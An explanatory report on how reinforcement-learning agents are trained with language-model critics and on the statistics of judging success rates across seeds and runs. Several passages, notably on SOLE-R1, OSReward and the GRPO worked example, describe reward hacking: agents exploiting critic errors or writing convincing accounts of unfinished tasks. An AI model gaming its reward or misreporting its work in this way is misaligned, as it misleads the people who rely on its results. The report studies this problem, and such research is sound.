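# Success rates of reinforcement-learning agents trained with language-model feedback: what counts as evidence, and what a single run can show

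## How a language model trains an agent, and what a success rate claims

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent or a policy, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, for example by clicking through a desktop, moving a robot arm, or answering a question. The result receives a numerical grade, called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent to make behavior that earned a high reward more likely. Traditionally, engineers wrote the rule for calculating the reward. This is often feasible for a video game or a simulated robot, but it is much harder for a task such as tidying a spreadsheet the way its owner wants. Many researchers therefore use a large language model to grade the results, or a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text.

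Papers on agents trained with language-model feedback usually report a rise in success rate, the share of attempts that pass a stated check. The rate can rise because the agent got better at its task, because the training run was lucky, or because the agent learned to produce whatever the grading model scores highly.

### The training loop

An episode is one attempt at a task. The agent receives an observation (such as a screenshot and the instruction to rename a file), takes an action, receives the next observation, and continues until it stops or runs out of steps. This report calls the model that grades the episode the critic. Textbooks use that word for something else. In the tutorial *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the critic predicts how much reward to expect, which makes training more stable but does not supply the reward.

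*Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026) describes a simple version of the full training loop. The agent operates a computer by clicking, typing, scrolling and dragging. When an episode ends, a small vision-language model receives the final screenshot and the original instruction, and outputs 1 if the task looks complete and 0 if it does not. It does not receive the agent's earlier actions or reasoning. The algorithm uses that output to adjust the agent's parameters slightly before the next episode. For the test tasks, the researchers had true success labels that they never showed to the agent.

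### Forms of feedback

A verdict of this kind carries one bit of information per episode. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* that one bit contains very little information about what went wrong or how to fix it.

A numerical score gives more information because it can reflect partial progress. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a vision-language model to estimate a robot's progress on its task from video, on a scale from −100 to 100. A robot that has closed its gripper around a can gets a higher score than one that never approached it, even if neither has lifted the can.

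In other systems, the critic only picks the better of two attempts. A second model, the reward model, then learns to give scores that reproduce those preferences, usually through the Bradley–Terry formula. The formula sets the probability that attempt A beats attempt B at 1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B)), where R_A and R_B are the two attempts' total scores. Equal scores give each attempt a 50% chance, and a one-point lead raises the leader's chance to 73%. Training usually alternates between updating the reward model on new preferences and training the agent on the reward model's scores, as *VLM-AR3L* (2026) describes. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, 2026) replaced the pairs with ranked lists of several attempts. Either way, the agent trains on an imitation of the critic's judgement, so the reward model can add errors of its own.

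A rubric splits the judgement into written criteria, whereas an ordinary language-model judge typically applies implicit ones, according to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026). The critic marks the attempt against the list, and the marks are combined into a single number. Even with written criteria, the reward still depends on the judging model. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports an experiment that held the rubric constant and varied the judge, which made a meaningful difference to the trained policy.

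The language model can also write the reward as program code instead of taking part in the episodes. In *Eureka*, an early example, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the source code of a simulated environment and a short task description, and asked it for a reward function in Python. GPT-4 wrote 16 candidates at a time. The system trained an agent on each working candidate, scored the agents with a ground-truth measure of the task, and returned the best candidate to GPT-4 with a summary of its training. Each search ran for five rounds, and the researchers ran five searches per task, for a total of 400 candidates. The agents trained only on the written code, but the system used the ground-truth measure to choose among the reward functions, so the results are weak evidence about tasks where no such measure exists.

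According to the abstract of Eureka, the generated rewards outperform those of human experts on 83% of 29 tasks. In the results section, they are reported as better than or on par with the human rewards on all nine tasks in one suite and on 15 of 20 in another. That is 24 of 29, or 83%, so the 83% in the abstract seems to include ties.

Finally, the critic can write prose. Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Language Actor-Critic*, had a language model predict what would follow from an agent's action and write a critique of it. The same underlying model, given a different prompt, used the critique to revise the action, and training then pushed the agent towards the revised version. The information given to such critics varies a good deal. The prompt in *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) gives the critic the official final score of the episode and asks for one or two suggestions based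 strictly on it, with no praise. That critic explains a known result, whereas Sumyk and Kosovan's critic has the harder job of working out whether the agent succeeded.

### From verdicts to updates

Many of these systems turn grades into updates with group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The agent makes a group of attempts at the same task, the critic gives each one a reward r, and the algorithm computes an advantage for each attempt:

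A = (r − mean) / std

The mean and standard deviation are calculated from the rewards in the group. If an attempt's advantage is positive, the algorithm raises the probability of the words or actions in that attempt; if it is negative, the algorithm lowers it. The advantage therefore measures an attempt only relative to the other attempts in its group.

If an agent makes a group of eight attempts to save a document under a new name and the critic accepts two, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each accepted attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each of the other six gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. But perhaps only one of the accepted attempts saved the file. In the other, the agent typed the new name into the dialog box and stopped, and the task looked finished in the final screenshot. That attempt also gets +1.73, because the formula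 uses only the critic's rewards.

*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that, with pass-or-fail rewards, the advantage of an accepted attempt is the square root of the ratio of rejected to accepted attempts.

| Accepted out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
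| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | no update | – |

An attempt gets the strongest push when it is the only one accepted. On a task that the agent almost never solves, that acceptance may well be the critic's mistake. Some variants weaken the push. Dr. GRPO, for instance, leaves out the division by the standard deviation, which would reduce +2.65 to +0.875, but a mistaken acceptance still gets the same push as a real success.

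*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checkers, describes an idealized analysis showing that GRPO raises the probability of success above the starting model's. Gupta and Joshi note that the analysis holds for any pass-or-fail reward, so GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including false positives.

### What the success rate measures

Three quantities are easily confused. The training reward is the score that the critic gives and the algorithm tries to increase. The true objective is what the designers want done. Measured success is the result of a stated check, ideally one that was not used in training. Gupta and Joshi list a case in which training reward and measured success diverged. Unit tests that let some wrong programs through inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, while accuracy on problems held out of training changed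 by only 0.20. The checker in that case was a set of programmed tests, but the same mechanism can apply when the critic is a language model.

A success rate also applies to one saved agent. A run is one complete training. A number called the seed fixes the run's random choices, such as the agent's early exploratory actions, and two runs that differ only in their seeds normally produce different agents. During a run, researchers save copies of the agent, called checkpoints. To evaluate a checkpoint, they switch off the updates and let it attempt the task in a set of evaluation episodes. The success rate is the share of episodes that pass the check. Researchers then compare it with the success rate of a baseline, which may be the agent before training or an agent trained with another method.

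Choices at each of these points affect the final number. Ma and colleagues trained five agents on each final reward function, evaluated ten checkpoints from each run, kept the best result from each, and averaged the five results. The best of ten noisy measurements tends to be higher than the agent's typical performance. Ma and colleagues scored every method this way, so the comparison between methods is more reliable than the absolute scores.

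Papers usually make claims about a training method, not only about one saved agent. "This policy succeeded in 14 of 20 episodes" describes a single policy, and the 20 episodes support it. The claim "This critic trains better agents" needs evidence from several runs, because it is about a method that other people would use in new runs.

### One claim taken apart: SOLE-R1

The SOLE-R1 paper, from March 2026, makes a claim of the second sort and documents it unusually well. At each step the critic, a model with eight billion parameters, receives the goal, recent video frames and its own previous progress estimate. It writes a short passage of reasoning and outputs a new estimate, which the system clips, rescales and uses as the only reward. The robot begins with random actions and has no demonstrations. Schroeder and colleagues tested this on 40 manipulation tasks, in four families of simulated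 environments and on real robot arms, and report at least 50% success on 24 of them. With GPT-5 as the critic, the agents reached that level on seven tasks, and with Gemini on five.

The strongest part of the design is that success is measured independently of the critic. In simulation, it is determined from the simulator's record of where the objects are. On the real robots, it is judged by physical criteria that the researchers set, such as a tape mark that a drawer must reach. Neither the agent nor the critic has access to these signals during training. The researchers could therefore compare each critic's progress estimates with what the agent had achieved. For the general-purpose models the two often diverged, because the agents found behaviour that earned high progress estimates while true success stayed near zero. This is reward hacking, in which an agent raises its training reward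 by exploiting errors in that reward, and a success rate computed from the critics' own scores would have missed it. In a hand review of 100 episodes, 42% of the GPT-5 failures were traced mainly to the model detecting a success that had not happened, for example by mistaking a blocked camera view for a lifted object, compared with 9% for SOLE-R1.

Each result rests on few runs. Simulated results average three seeds, with about 20 episodes per evaluation. Each real-robot result comes from one seed and about ten episodes, so a single episode changes the success rate by about ten percentage points, and there is no way to tell how much a second run would have differed. The real-robot runs were probably not repeated because the system manages only about 1,500 robot actions an hour and a person has to reset the scene by hand. Even so, the total of 24 tasks combines results backed by quite different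 amounts of evidence.

An episode counts as a success if the robot meets the condition at any moment, even if it does not hold. That is the natural definition for touching a strawberry, but for picking up a can, it means that a robot succeeds even if it lifts the can and drops it at once. Schroeder and colleagues state this rule and say that it follows earlier work, but a reader who pictures a robot holding a can will still overestimate what counts as success. The 50% threshold can mislead in a similar way, since a "solved" task may be one that the agent fails half the time.

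The comparison with other critics is harder to assess because the set-ups differed. SOLE-R1 receives views from both an external camera and one on the robot's wrist, while GPT-5 and Gemini receive only the external view. The researchers chose that arrangement because, of several they tested on ten simple simulated tasks, it worked best for the two general models. On the real robots, however, those models also graded only ten of the 20 frames in each episode, and their slower grading lengthened experiments to as much as five hours, compared with two for SOLE-R1. The gap on the real robots therefore reflects the whole set-up, not only the quality of judgement. Both general models also now have successors.

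The critic had not seen the tasks that the paper calls "unseen", but each agent learned its task from scratch and was then evaluated on that same task. The results are evidence that the critic generalizes, but they do not test whether an agent that has learned to open one drawer can open another.

### Four ways a reported gain can mislead

Chance is the simplest explanation for a difference between two success rates. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compares variants of GRPO on a small language model trained on school mathematics, with feedback from an answer checker rather than a language-model critic. One variant, Dr. GRPO, scored 0.529 and 0.544 on two seeds, while a run of standard GRPO scored 0.526. Dr. GRPO led by 0.003 and 0.018, but its two runs differed by 0.015, so the choice of seed could account for the lead.

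A critic's errors produce another kind of gain, one that can recur in every run. *OSReward* (2026), which tested critics for agents that use computers, found that their dominant failure is accepting incomplete tasks as successes, because they rely more on the agent's written account than on the screen. Training with such a critic rewards the agent for writing a convincing account. If the same critic also computes the published success rate, that rate includes its mistakes.

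The gain may also be real but look large only because the baseline is weak. Sumyk and Kosovan adjusted their critic's verdicts for its estimated error rates and improved success by an average of 12.6 percentage points over the agent before fine-tuning. The improvement was 5.1 points over an agent fine-tuned on the unadjusted verdicts, and only this smaller figure measures the effect of the adjustment. An agent trained on programmed success checks is a still stronger baseline. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, report that training with their critic matched or beat that baseline on held-out goals, and they believe their critic is the first to do so.

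Finally, a gain can be limited to the environment or conditions used in training. Song and colleagues trained language models to answer, receive a written critique and answer again. With the standard method, the second answers improved but the first ones hardly did. The models had become better at using critiques, so a user who asks a question once, without a critique, would notice little change.

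## What sampling theory says about one run and several

A measured success rate depends partly on luck, both in which episodes the agent is tested on and in how well its training run happened to go. Running more test episodes reduces only the first source of luck.

### Two sources of error

Suppose a researcher trains n agents by the same method, each with its own seed, and evaluates each one in m episodes. Every agent has a true success rate, the share of episodes it would pass if the evaluation went on forever. These true rates scatter around the method's average, p, with a standard deviation of s_b (the between-run standard deviation). Each agent's measured rate also misses its own true rate by some amount, because m is finite. If the episodes are independent, the variance of that miss is about p(1 − p)/m. The two deviations are unrelated, so their variances add, and averaging over n runs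 divides the sum by n:

SE² = s_b² / n + p(1 − p) / (nm)

SE, the standard error, is the typical distance between the measured mean and the method's true average.

If p = 0.6, m = 100 and s_b = 5 percentage points, the between-run term for one run is 0.05² = 0.0025 and the episode term is 0.6 × 0.4 / 100 = 0.0024. They sum to 0.0049, whose square root is 0.07, so a single run has a standard error of 7 points. The difference between two single runs, one per method, has a standard error of √2 × 7, or about 10 points. A paper that reports 60% for its baseline and 68% for its new method, with one run of each, therefore gives very little evidence that the new method is better. Two equally good methods would differ by at least 8 points, in either direction, about 42% of the time.

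| Runs per method | Episodes per run | Error of one method's mean (points) | Error of the difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 7.0 | 9.9 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 5.2 | 7.4 |
| 1 | unlimited | 5.0 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 100 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 100 | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 100 | 2.2 | 3.1 |

With one run per method, evaluating 1,000 episodes instead of 100 lowers the error of the difference between methods only from 9.9 points to 7.4. Spreading the 1,000 episodes over ten runs lowers it to 3.1, but requires training each method nine more times.

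Very small evaluations are still worth enlarging. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, mentions a 36-sample evaluation whose ranking changed when it was enlarged to 500. At p = 0.6, a success rate estimated from 36 episodes has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, not counting variation between runs.

The value of s_b varies widely between settings. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports half a point or less for a large code model, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) about 4.4 points for a fine-tuned 35-billion-parameter model, and *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) as much as 6.9 points on one benchmark. Five points is therefore a fairly pessimistic but realistic value.

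The formula also assumes that each episode uses a newly drawn task, but most benchmarks reuse a fixed list. For measuring success on that list alone, p(1 − p)/m overstates the variance, because tasks that the agent always or never solves add no randomness. But if the list is meant to represent a wider range of tasks, any way in which it is unrepresentative affects every run, and averaging over more training runs does not remove that error.

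### Intervals for one agent's success rate

The textbook 95% interval for a proportion is the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It works badly for small samples and extreme rates. For nine successes in ten episodes, for example, it runs from 71% to 109%.

Two better intervals are in common use. The Wilson interval contains every candidate rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured one, with the standard error calculated from the candidate rate. For nine successes out of ten, it runs from 60% to 98%. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities and excludes a candidate rate if, at that rate, a result at least as high as the measured one, or at least as low, would have a probability under 2.5%. For nine out of ten, it runs from 55% to nearly 100%. Clopper–Pearson guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than necessary, while Wilson's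 coverage is close to 95% on average. By 100 episodes the choice hardly matters. For 60 successes, Wilson gives 50% to 69% and Clopper–Pearson gives 50% to 70%.

Both intervals describe one saved agent. As the number of episodes grows, they narrow around that agent's true rate, but they don't account for the rates of other agents trained the same way. For 600 successes in 1,000 episodes, the Wilson interval is 57% to 63%. Even if the method's average were exactly 60%, more than half of new runs would have a true rate outside that interval if s_b = 5. The interval may be enough for a company that plans to deploy this particular agent, but a claim about the training method needs an interval based on the variation among runs.

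A confidence interval for a method's mean does not describe what a single new run will do. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the standard error shrinks towards zero as runs accumulate, but the spread of results across runs does not. The spread is therefore the relevant measure for someone who can train only one agent.

### How many runs a comparison needs

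The number of runs follows from the size of the difference that a researcher wants to be able to detect. Let s be the standard deviation of measured scores among runs of one method. With n runs per method, the difference between the two means has a standard error of s√(2/n). A test declares a difference when the measured gap exceeds z_a standard errors. To clear that bar with a chosen probability, called the power, the true difference d must lie a further z_b standard errors above it. So d = (z_a + z_b) s√(2/n), which rearranges to

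n = 2(z_a + z_b)² s² / d²

for each method. The usual choices are a 5% false-alarm rate, for which z_a = 1.96, and 80% power, for which z_b = 0.84. With s = 5, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 16 runs per method, and detecting a 2-point difference takes about 98.

| Spread of measured scores, s | To detect 5 points | To detect 3 points | To detect 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 3 runs | 7 runs | 16 runs |
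| 5 points | 16 runs | 44 runs | 98 runs |
| 7 points | 31 runs | 85 runs | 192 runs |

The bottom row corresponds to the earlier example with 100 episodes per run, because s includes evaluation noise as well as s_b. The middle row assumes that each run has enough episodes to make that noise negligible. For small n, the researcher needs a run or two more than the formula gives, because s also has to be estimated from the data.

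Reinforcement-learning papers typically fall far short of these numbers. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) illustrate both mistakes that can result, using agents that learned to make a simulated cheetah run from a programmed reward. In one example, they compared two sets of five runs of the same algorithm, and a standard test found a significant difference (p = 0.031). In another, they compared five runs each of two variants of that algorithm. The average scores were 3,523 and 4,905, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.1). They calculated that even a one-sided test with five runs of each variant would miss a true difference of that size 51% of the time, and that ten runs of each would cut the risk to 19%. When they used ten runs of each, the p-value fell to 0.0037.

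The calculation needs a value for s, and small pilots estimate it poorly. According to Colas and colleagues, an estimate from five runs is about 6% too low on average, and an error of 40% is not unusual. In one of their examples, underestimating s by that much leads a researcher to plan for 7 runs when 17 are needed. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs, which is more than most papers use for the whole experiment.

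Pooling variance estimates across configurations reduces the number of runs each one needs. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) compares 16 configurations of a small language model, measured by prediction loss. With one run per configuration, the full analysis would have had as many unknowns as observations, so it could not have measured run noise directly. The experiment therefore used five runs of one configuration and two runs of each of the other 15. Half the squared difference within each pair is a crude estimate of the run variance. Combined, the 15 pairs and the five repeats provide as much information about that variance as 20 runs of a single configuration would. The pooled estimate of s was 0.0036, which implies a standard error of about 0.0018 for the average effect of one ingredient when each configuration has a single run. An indirect method that uses only one run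 per configuration gave a standard error of 0.0102. Pooling assumes that every configuration is equally noisy, which may be false if one of them sometimes collapses in training.

### Pairing runs by seed

Researchers can sometimes compare two methods more precisely with the same number of runs by giving both methods the same seeds and analysing the difference within each pair. If a particular order of the training data helps both methods, its effect cancels. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) strongly recommends this pairing, with a new seed for every source of randomness in each pair.

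*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) calculates how much pairing helps. If both methods have the same standard deviation s, and their scores have a correlation of ρ across n seeds, the variance of the mean difference is 2s²(1 − ρ)/n. A correlation of 0.5 therefore halves the number of runs needed for a given precision. Pairing doesn't help if the correlation is zero, and it makes the comparison less precise if the correlation is negative. In a simulated economy where a government learns tax policy, Sharma compared policies with and without a basic income and found correlations between 0.68 and 0.99 over 22 seeds. Under one training objective, the basic income lowered wealth inequality by 0.039 on the Gini scale. The 95% interval for the change was −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing and −0.097 to 0.018 without it.

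Such high correlations are less likely when the agent is a language model. Two methods may start with the same data order, but their models differ after the first update and write different answers, so the shared randomness soon matters less.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning*, trained a vision-language model to answer questions about images. The reward came mainly from checking the final answer against a known one, with no language-model critic. They ran their method, VEP-RL, and a strong baseline, DAPO, with the same three seeds, which gave three pairs of runs to compare on average accuracy across 14 benchmarks.

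| | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 84.64 | 84.18 | 84.79 | 84.54 |
| VEP-RL | 87.88 | 87.88 | 87.29 | 87.68 |
| Gain | 3.24 | 3.70 | 2.50 | 3.15 |

The three gains have a standard deviation of 0.61, so their mean has a standard error of 0.61/√3 = 0.35. Dividing the mean by its standard error gives t = 9.00. Three gains give only two degrees of freedom, so the multiplier for a 95% interval is 4.30 instead of 1.96. The interval is therefore 1.64 to 4.65 points, and the p-value is 0.012.

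Pairing made the result look less precise here. The worst seed for VEP-RL was the best for DAPO, and the correlation across the three seeds is about −0.69. An unpaired comparison of the same six scores (Welch's t-test, which allows the two methods to have different spreads) gives a narrower interval, from about 2.4 to 3.9. But a correlation calculated from three pairs is almost meaningless, so it doesn't show that seeds that help one method tend to hurt the other. It would also be wrong to try both analyses and report the narrower interval. Xiao and colleagues paired the runs and reported the paired result.

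The p-value of 0.012 depends on the assumption that the gains are independent and normally distributed, and three gains are far too few to check normality. Without normality, the evidence looks much weaker. If the methods were equally good and each gain were as likely to be negative as positive, all three would have the same sign a quarter of the time. A test based only on signs needs at least six pairs to give a p-value below 0.05, even when every gain has the same sign.

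Assuming that scores are normally distributed can be risky in reinforcement learning. Tanaka and Mahmood trained two standard algorithms 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks with programmed rewards, and only about 32% of the resulting score distributions were compatible with a normal distribution. Some had two peaks. On one task, about 30% of one algorithm's runs failed. At that rate, three runs would all avoid failure about a third of the time, and a t-test on those three would give a narrow interval around a misleadingly high mean.

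VEP-RL's worst run beat the best DAPO run by 2.5 points, which is still fairly convincing evidence of a gain, though the size of the gain is less certain. The interval also applies only to these 14 benchmarks and this one starting model, since the researchers did not repeat the runs on their other two.

### Choosing the best run or checkpoint

All these calculations assume that the researcher reports every run. If runs come from the same normal distribution, the best of three lies on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, the best of five 1.16, and the best of ten 1.54.

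In the example with p = 0.6 and s = 7, the best of five runs would score about 68% on average, though the method's true average is 60%. Part of that excess is real, because the top-scoring agent probably is better than the other four. Differences between runs account for about half of the variance, so the same agent would score about 64% on a fresh evaluation. A new run of the method would still score about 60%.

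Reporting the best run for both methods does not always remove the bias. Suppose two methods have equal averages but spreads of 7 and 3 points. Comparing the best of five runs from each will then favor the more variable method by almost 5 points on average.

Choosing a checkpoint by its score on the test data has the same effect. The bias is usually smaller than when choosing among separate runs, because checkpoints from one run resemble each other, but it grows with the number of checkpoints. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) describes a case in which the bias reversed a ranking. An Atari-playing method called CURL had appeared to beat an older one called DER, but the reported CURL results came from a procedure that used maximum scores. Under the same procedure, DER scored far above the published CURL results.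 The paper's other experiments also strongly favored DER.

The simplest remedy is to choose the checkpoint on separate validation tasks or to fix it in advance. *DyJR* (2026), a study of language models trained on mathematics with automatically checked answers, instead evaluated checkpoints every 80 steps on the six test benchmarks and picked the one with the highest average. The paper reports that the best checkpoint was the last one, step 240, in every run of the main comparison, so the selection did not change those results. It also warns that the practice can bias results upwards.

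### Bootstrap intervals and the demand for 100 seeds

Many researchers use the bootstrap to avoid assuming normality. They draw n scores at random from their n runs, allowing repeats, and calculate the mean. They repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the means as the interval. With very few runs, the interval is too narrow because the resamples can contain only the scores already observed, and the method doesn't correct for the uncertainty in estimating the spread from so few scores. For five runs, it is typically about a third narrower than the t-interval.

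Colas and colleagues measured how often statistical tests give false positives by repeatedly drawing two groups from 42 runs of the same algorithm and testing for a difference between them. With five runs per group, the bootstrap's false positive rate was about 10% instead of the intended 5%, while the rate for Welch's test was only slightly above 5%. They advise against using the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs.

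Agarwal and colleagues reached a more permissive conclusion. They trained each of five algorithms 100 times on 26 Atari games, then drew small subsets of the runs to see what a paper with only a few runs might have reported. Their version of the bootstrap resamples the runs separately for each game and then combines the games. Its intervals were reliable with about ten or more runs per game but too narrow with three. The two findings are compatible because ten runs on each of 26 games give 260 scores, and errors on individual games partly cancel.

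The choice of summary statistic also mattered. The standard measure, the median score across games, needed 50 to 100 runs to give a stable comparison. With five runs it was also biased, and for one algorithm the bias equalled 36% of its reported improvement over a competitor. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which discards the top and bottom quarters of all scores and averages the rest. It needs far fewer runs, but it can hide failures in a quarter of a method's runs, and those failures may be the most important result for an agent that people will rely on.

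Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) make the most demanding estimate in *Position*, a paper on the limits of benchmarking. They ran eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 simple environments with programmed rewards, and treated the results as the true values. They then drew 1,000 simulated experiments from these results at each of several sample sizes and counted how often the bootstrap intervals missed the true values. They conclude that researchers should not rely on bootstrap intervals for general benchmarks with fewer than 100 seeds per algorithm and environment.

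That number is less general than it sounds. The description of Jordan and colleagues' main figure gives a minimum of 10, 50 or 100 seeds, depending on how the analysis weights the environments and the reference algorithms. Their task was also much harder than comparing two methods, because the intervals for all eight algorithms had to be correct at once. They therefore divided the permitted 5% error by 8 × 14 = 112. If each interval splits its share equally between its two ends, only about two of the 10,000 resamples lie beyond each end. A handful of runs is too few to estimate such extreme tails. Someone comparing one new critic with one baseline does not face this problem and can use a t-test, which widens its interval when runs are few.

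The compute needed for 100 seeds is easy to estimate for current models. One run of VEP-RL on its largest model takes 89 hours on a machine with eight GPUs, and a run of ordinary GRPO takes 86. A hundred runs of each would occupy that machine for two years, compared with 22 days for three of each. In the DyJR study, each run used about 640 GPU-hours, so 100 runs of two methods would take 128,000 GPU-hours. Each estimate covers one model and one set of benchmarks, and excludes failed runs and tuning.

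Whether 100 runs per method are worthwhile depends on how much scores vary between runs (s). For VEP-RL, where s is about a third of a point, 100 runs per method could detect a difference of 0.13 points, which is too small to be useful. If s is 5, the same 100 runs are just enough to detect a difference of 2 points. A fixed requirement of 100 seeds is therefore wasteful for some comparisons, but three seeds are too few to support a claimed 2-point gain when s is around 5.

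Jordan and colleagues accept that so many runs are usually impractical, and they base their main argument on this. They want researchers to make weaker claims about rankings and to run more controlled experiments on how a method works. Of the 144 empirical reinforcement-learning papers they surveyed from a 2022 conference, 131 compared performance on benchmarks, and only 51 included a controlled experiment of this kind. The power formula still applies to controlled experiments, but researchers can often design them to produce large effects. If a deliberate change to a critic shifts the success rate by 20 points, three runs per condition are enough to detect it even with s = 5.

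## Experiments that repeat the same training run

The direct way to measure variation between runs is to retrain the same agent, changing only the random seed. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) did this ten times with TRPO, then a standard algorithm, on the simulated running cheetah with its programmed reward. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves in each. The two averages looked as if they came from different algorithms. A t-test between the groups, averaged over the whole of training, gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016.

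The experiment shows that averages of five identical runs can differ widely, but it gives little evidence of how often they do. There are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, and a split that happens to put the best five together will show a large gap. When Colas and colleagues later tested random splits, they seldom found a significant difference.

Henderson and colleagues criticized reporting only the top few of several trials and averaging fewer than five. They did not say how many runs are enough, but suggested that power analysis could give a general idea. Later papers worked out those calculations and recommended better confidence intervals, but many researchers who train language models still use only one or three runs.

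Cao, Wen and Chen (2026), in *When Correct Solutions Repeat*, modify GRPO to give more credit to rare correct solutions, with rewards from an answer checker. They evaluate each model thoroughly, using 256 answers to each of 90 competition problems, but unless they state otherwise, each model comes from one training run with seed 42. Training time doesn't fully explain the lack of repeat runs. At their reported speeds, a run on a single GPU takes about 10.4 hours with ordinary GRPO and 11.1 with their method, so five runs of each would take about four and a half days, not counting evaluation.

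### How much identical runs differed in 2026

*Correctness vs Efficiency* reports some of the smallest spreads between seeds. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write programs, with unit tests as the reward, and repeated three of their training conditions with three seeds each. The model solved 61.6% of benchmark problems when trained with the full set of tests (standard deviation 0.2 points) and 61.7% with a looser set (standard deviation 0.5 points). A 7-billion-parameter model varied more, by about 0.7 to 1.0 points.

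The same 32-billion-parameter runs look less stable when measured by the share of programs that failed because they were wrong rather than too slow. On the hard problems, that share was 49.0% in the full-test condition, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points across runs. Two runs can therefore solve nearly the same share of problems overall but differ noticeably in how their programs fail.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* reports the largest swing in a success rate. The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model to reason in Greek, using worked examples instead of rewards. Three runs with different seeds scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. That 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or training recipe the project had measured, and the repeated runs overturned five conclusions the researchers had already written down.

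The low run scored 35.6 on logic, compared with 56.2 and 54.0 in the other two runs, and 41% of its answers lacked the requested final line, compared with 10% and 3%. The overall score appears to be an average over mathematics, commonsense and logic. If so, logic accounts for about 6.9 of the 7.5 points between the low run and the first one. The researchers interpret this as an occasional failure instead of ordinary variation between runs, which seems right, though one failure in three runs is little evidence of how often it would recur.

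The one accuracy effect that remained statistically significant was a 6.9-point difference between training recipes (p = 0.0008). It was smaller than the range across seeds, but it came from a comparison of 15 separately trained models.

*ParetoRSI-Gym*, in which AI agents choose fine-tuning data for small models, also used three training seeds for two of its three agent systems, but its main results give only the means. Its figure of 6.9 points is the most that an agent lost in any one subject by handing over its chosen checkpoint instead of the best one for that subject, not an estimate of variation between seeds. In a separate comparison of the software around the agents, the researchers ran each version once, so there is no measured spread to compare with the gains of 4.3, 2.6 and 0.2 points.

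With three runs and normally distributed scores, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation extends from about half the measured value to more than six times it.

| Model and training | Measure | Standard deviation over three runs (points) | 95% interval for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, code, full tests | Problems solved | 0.2 | 0.1 to 1.3 |
| 32B, code, looser tests | Problems solved | 0.5 | 0.3 to 3.1 |
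| 32B, code, full tests | Wrong programs on hard problems | 3.3 | 1.7 to 20.7 |
| 35B, Greek reasoning | Average score | 4.4 | 2.3 to 27.7 |

### An effect that changed sign

A spread between repeated runs is especially damaging when it is larger than the effect under study. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to follow a group conversation and decide at each point whether to speak or stay silent, writing out its reasoning before each decision. One version of the GRPO reward was given only for correct decisions. The other added a bonus when the decision depended on the reasoning. The researchers wanted to know whether the bonus increased that dependence.

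Their main measure was a "dependence gap", not a success rate. They recorded the share of decisions that changed when they replaced the model's reasoning with neutral filler, and the share that changed when they kept only the first half of the reasoning. The gap is the first share minus the second. Before training it was 0.403 − 0.277 = 0.126, so the content of the retained half helped keep decisions the same. They then trained three agents with each reward.

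| Reward | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | +0.046 | −0.070 | +0.110 | +0.029 | 0.091 |
| Accuracy plus bonus | +0.080 | +0.110 | +0.063 | +0.084 | 0.024 |

With the accuracy reward, the gap was positive in two runs and negative in one. Each result was statistically significant within its own run (p = 0.020, 0.0015 and 0.00000025). But each test covers many decisions by a single trained model, so it cannot show whether another run would give the same result.

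If Mendi and Bent had trained each agent only once, their conclusion would have depended on the seed. The bonus would have appeared to raise the gap by 0.13 to 0.18 compared with run 2 of the accuracy reward, but to do nothing or slight harm compared with run 3. Across all six runs, the difference in means is 0.056, with a p-value of about 0.4 on Welch's test. Mendi and Bent conclude that the training run, rather than the individual decision, is the right unit for comparing rewards. They are equally cautious about decision quality, which scored 0.536 before training and 0.520 and 0.549 after it, because these differences fall within the variation between runs.

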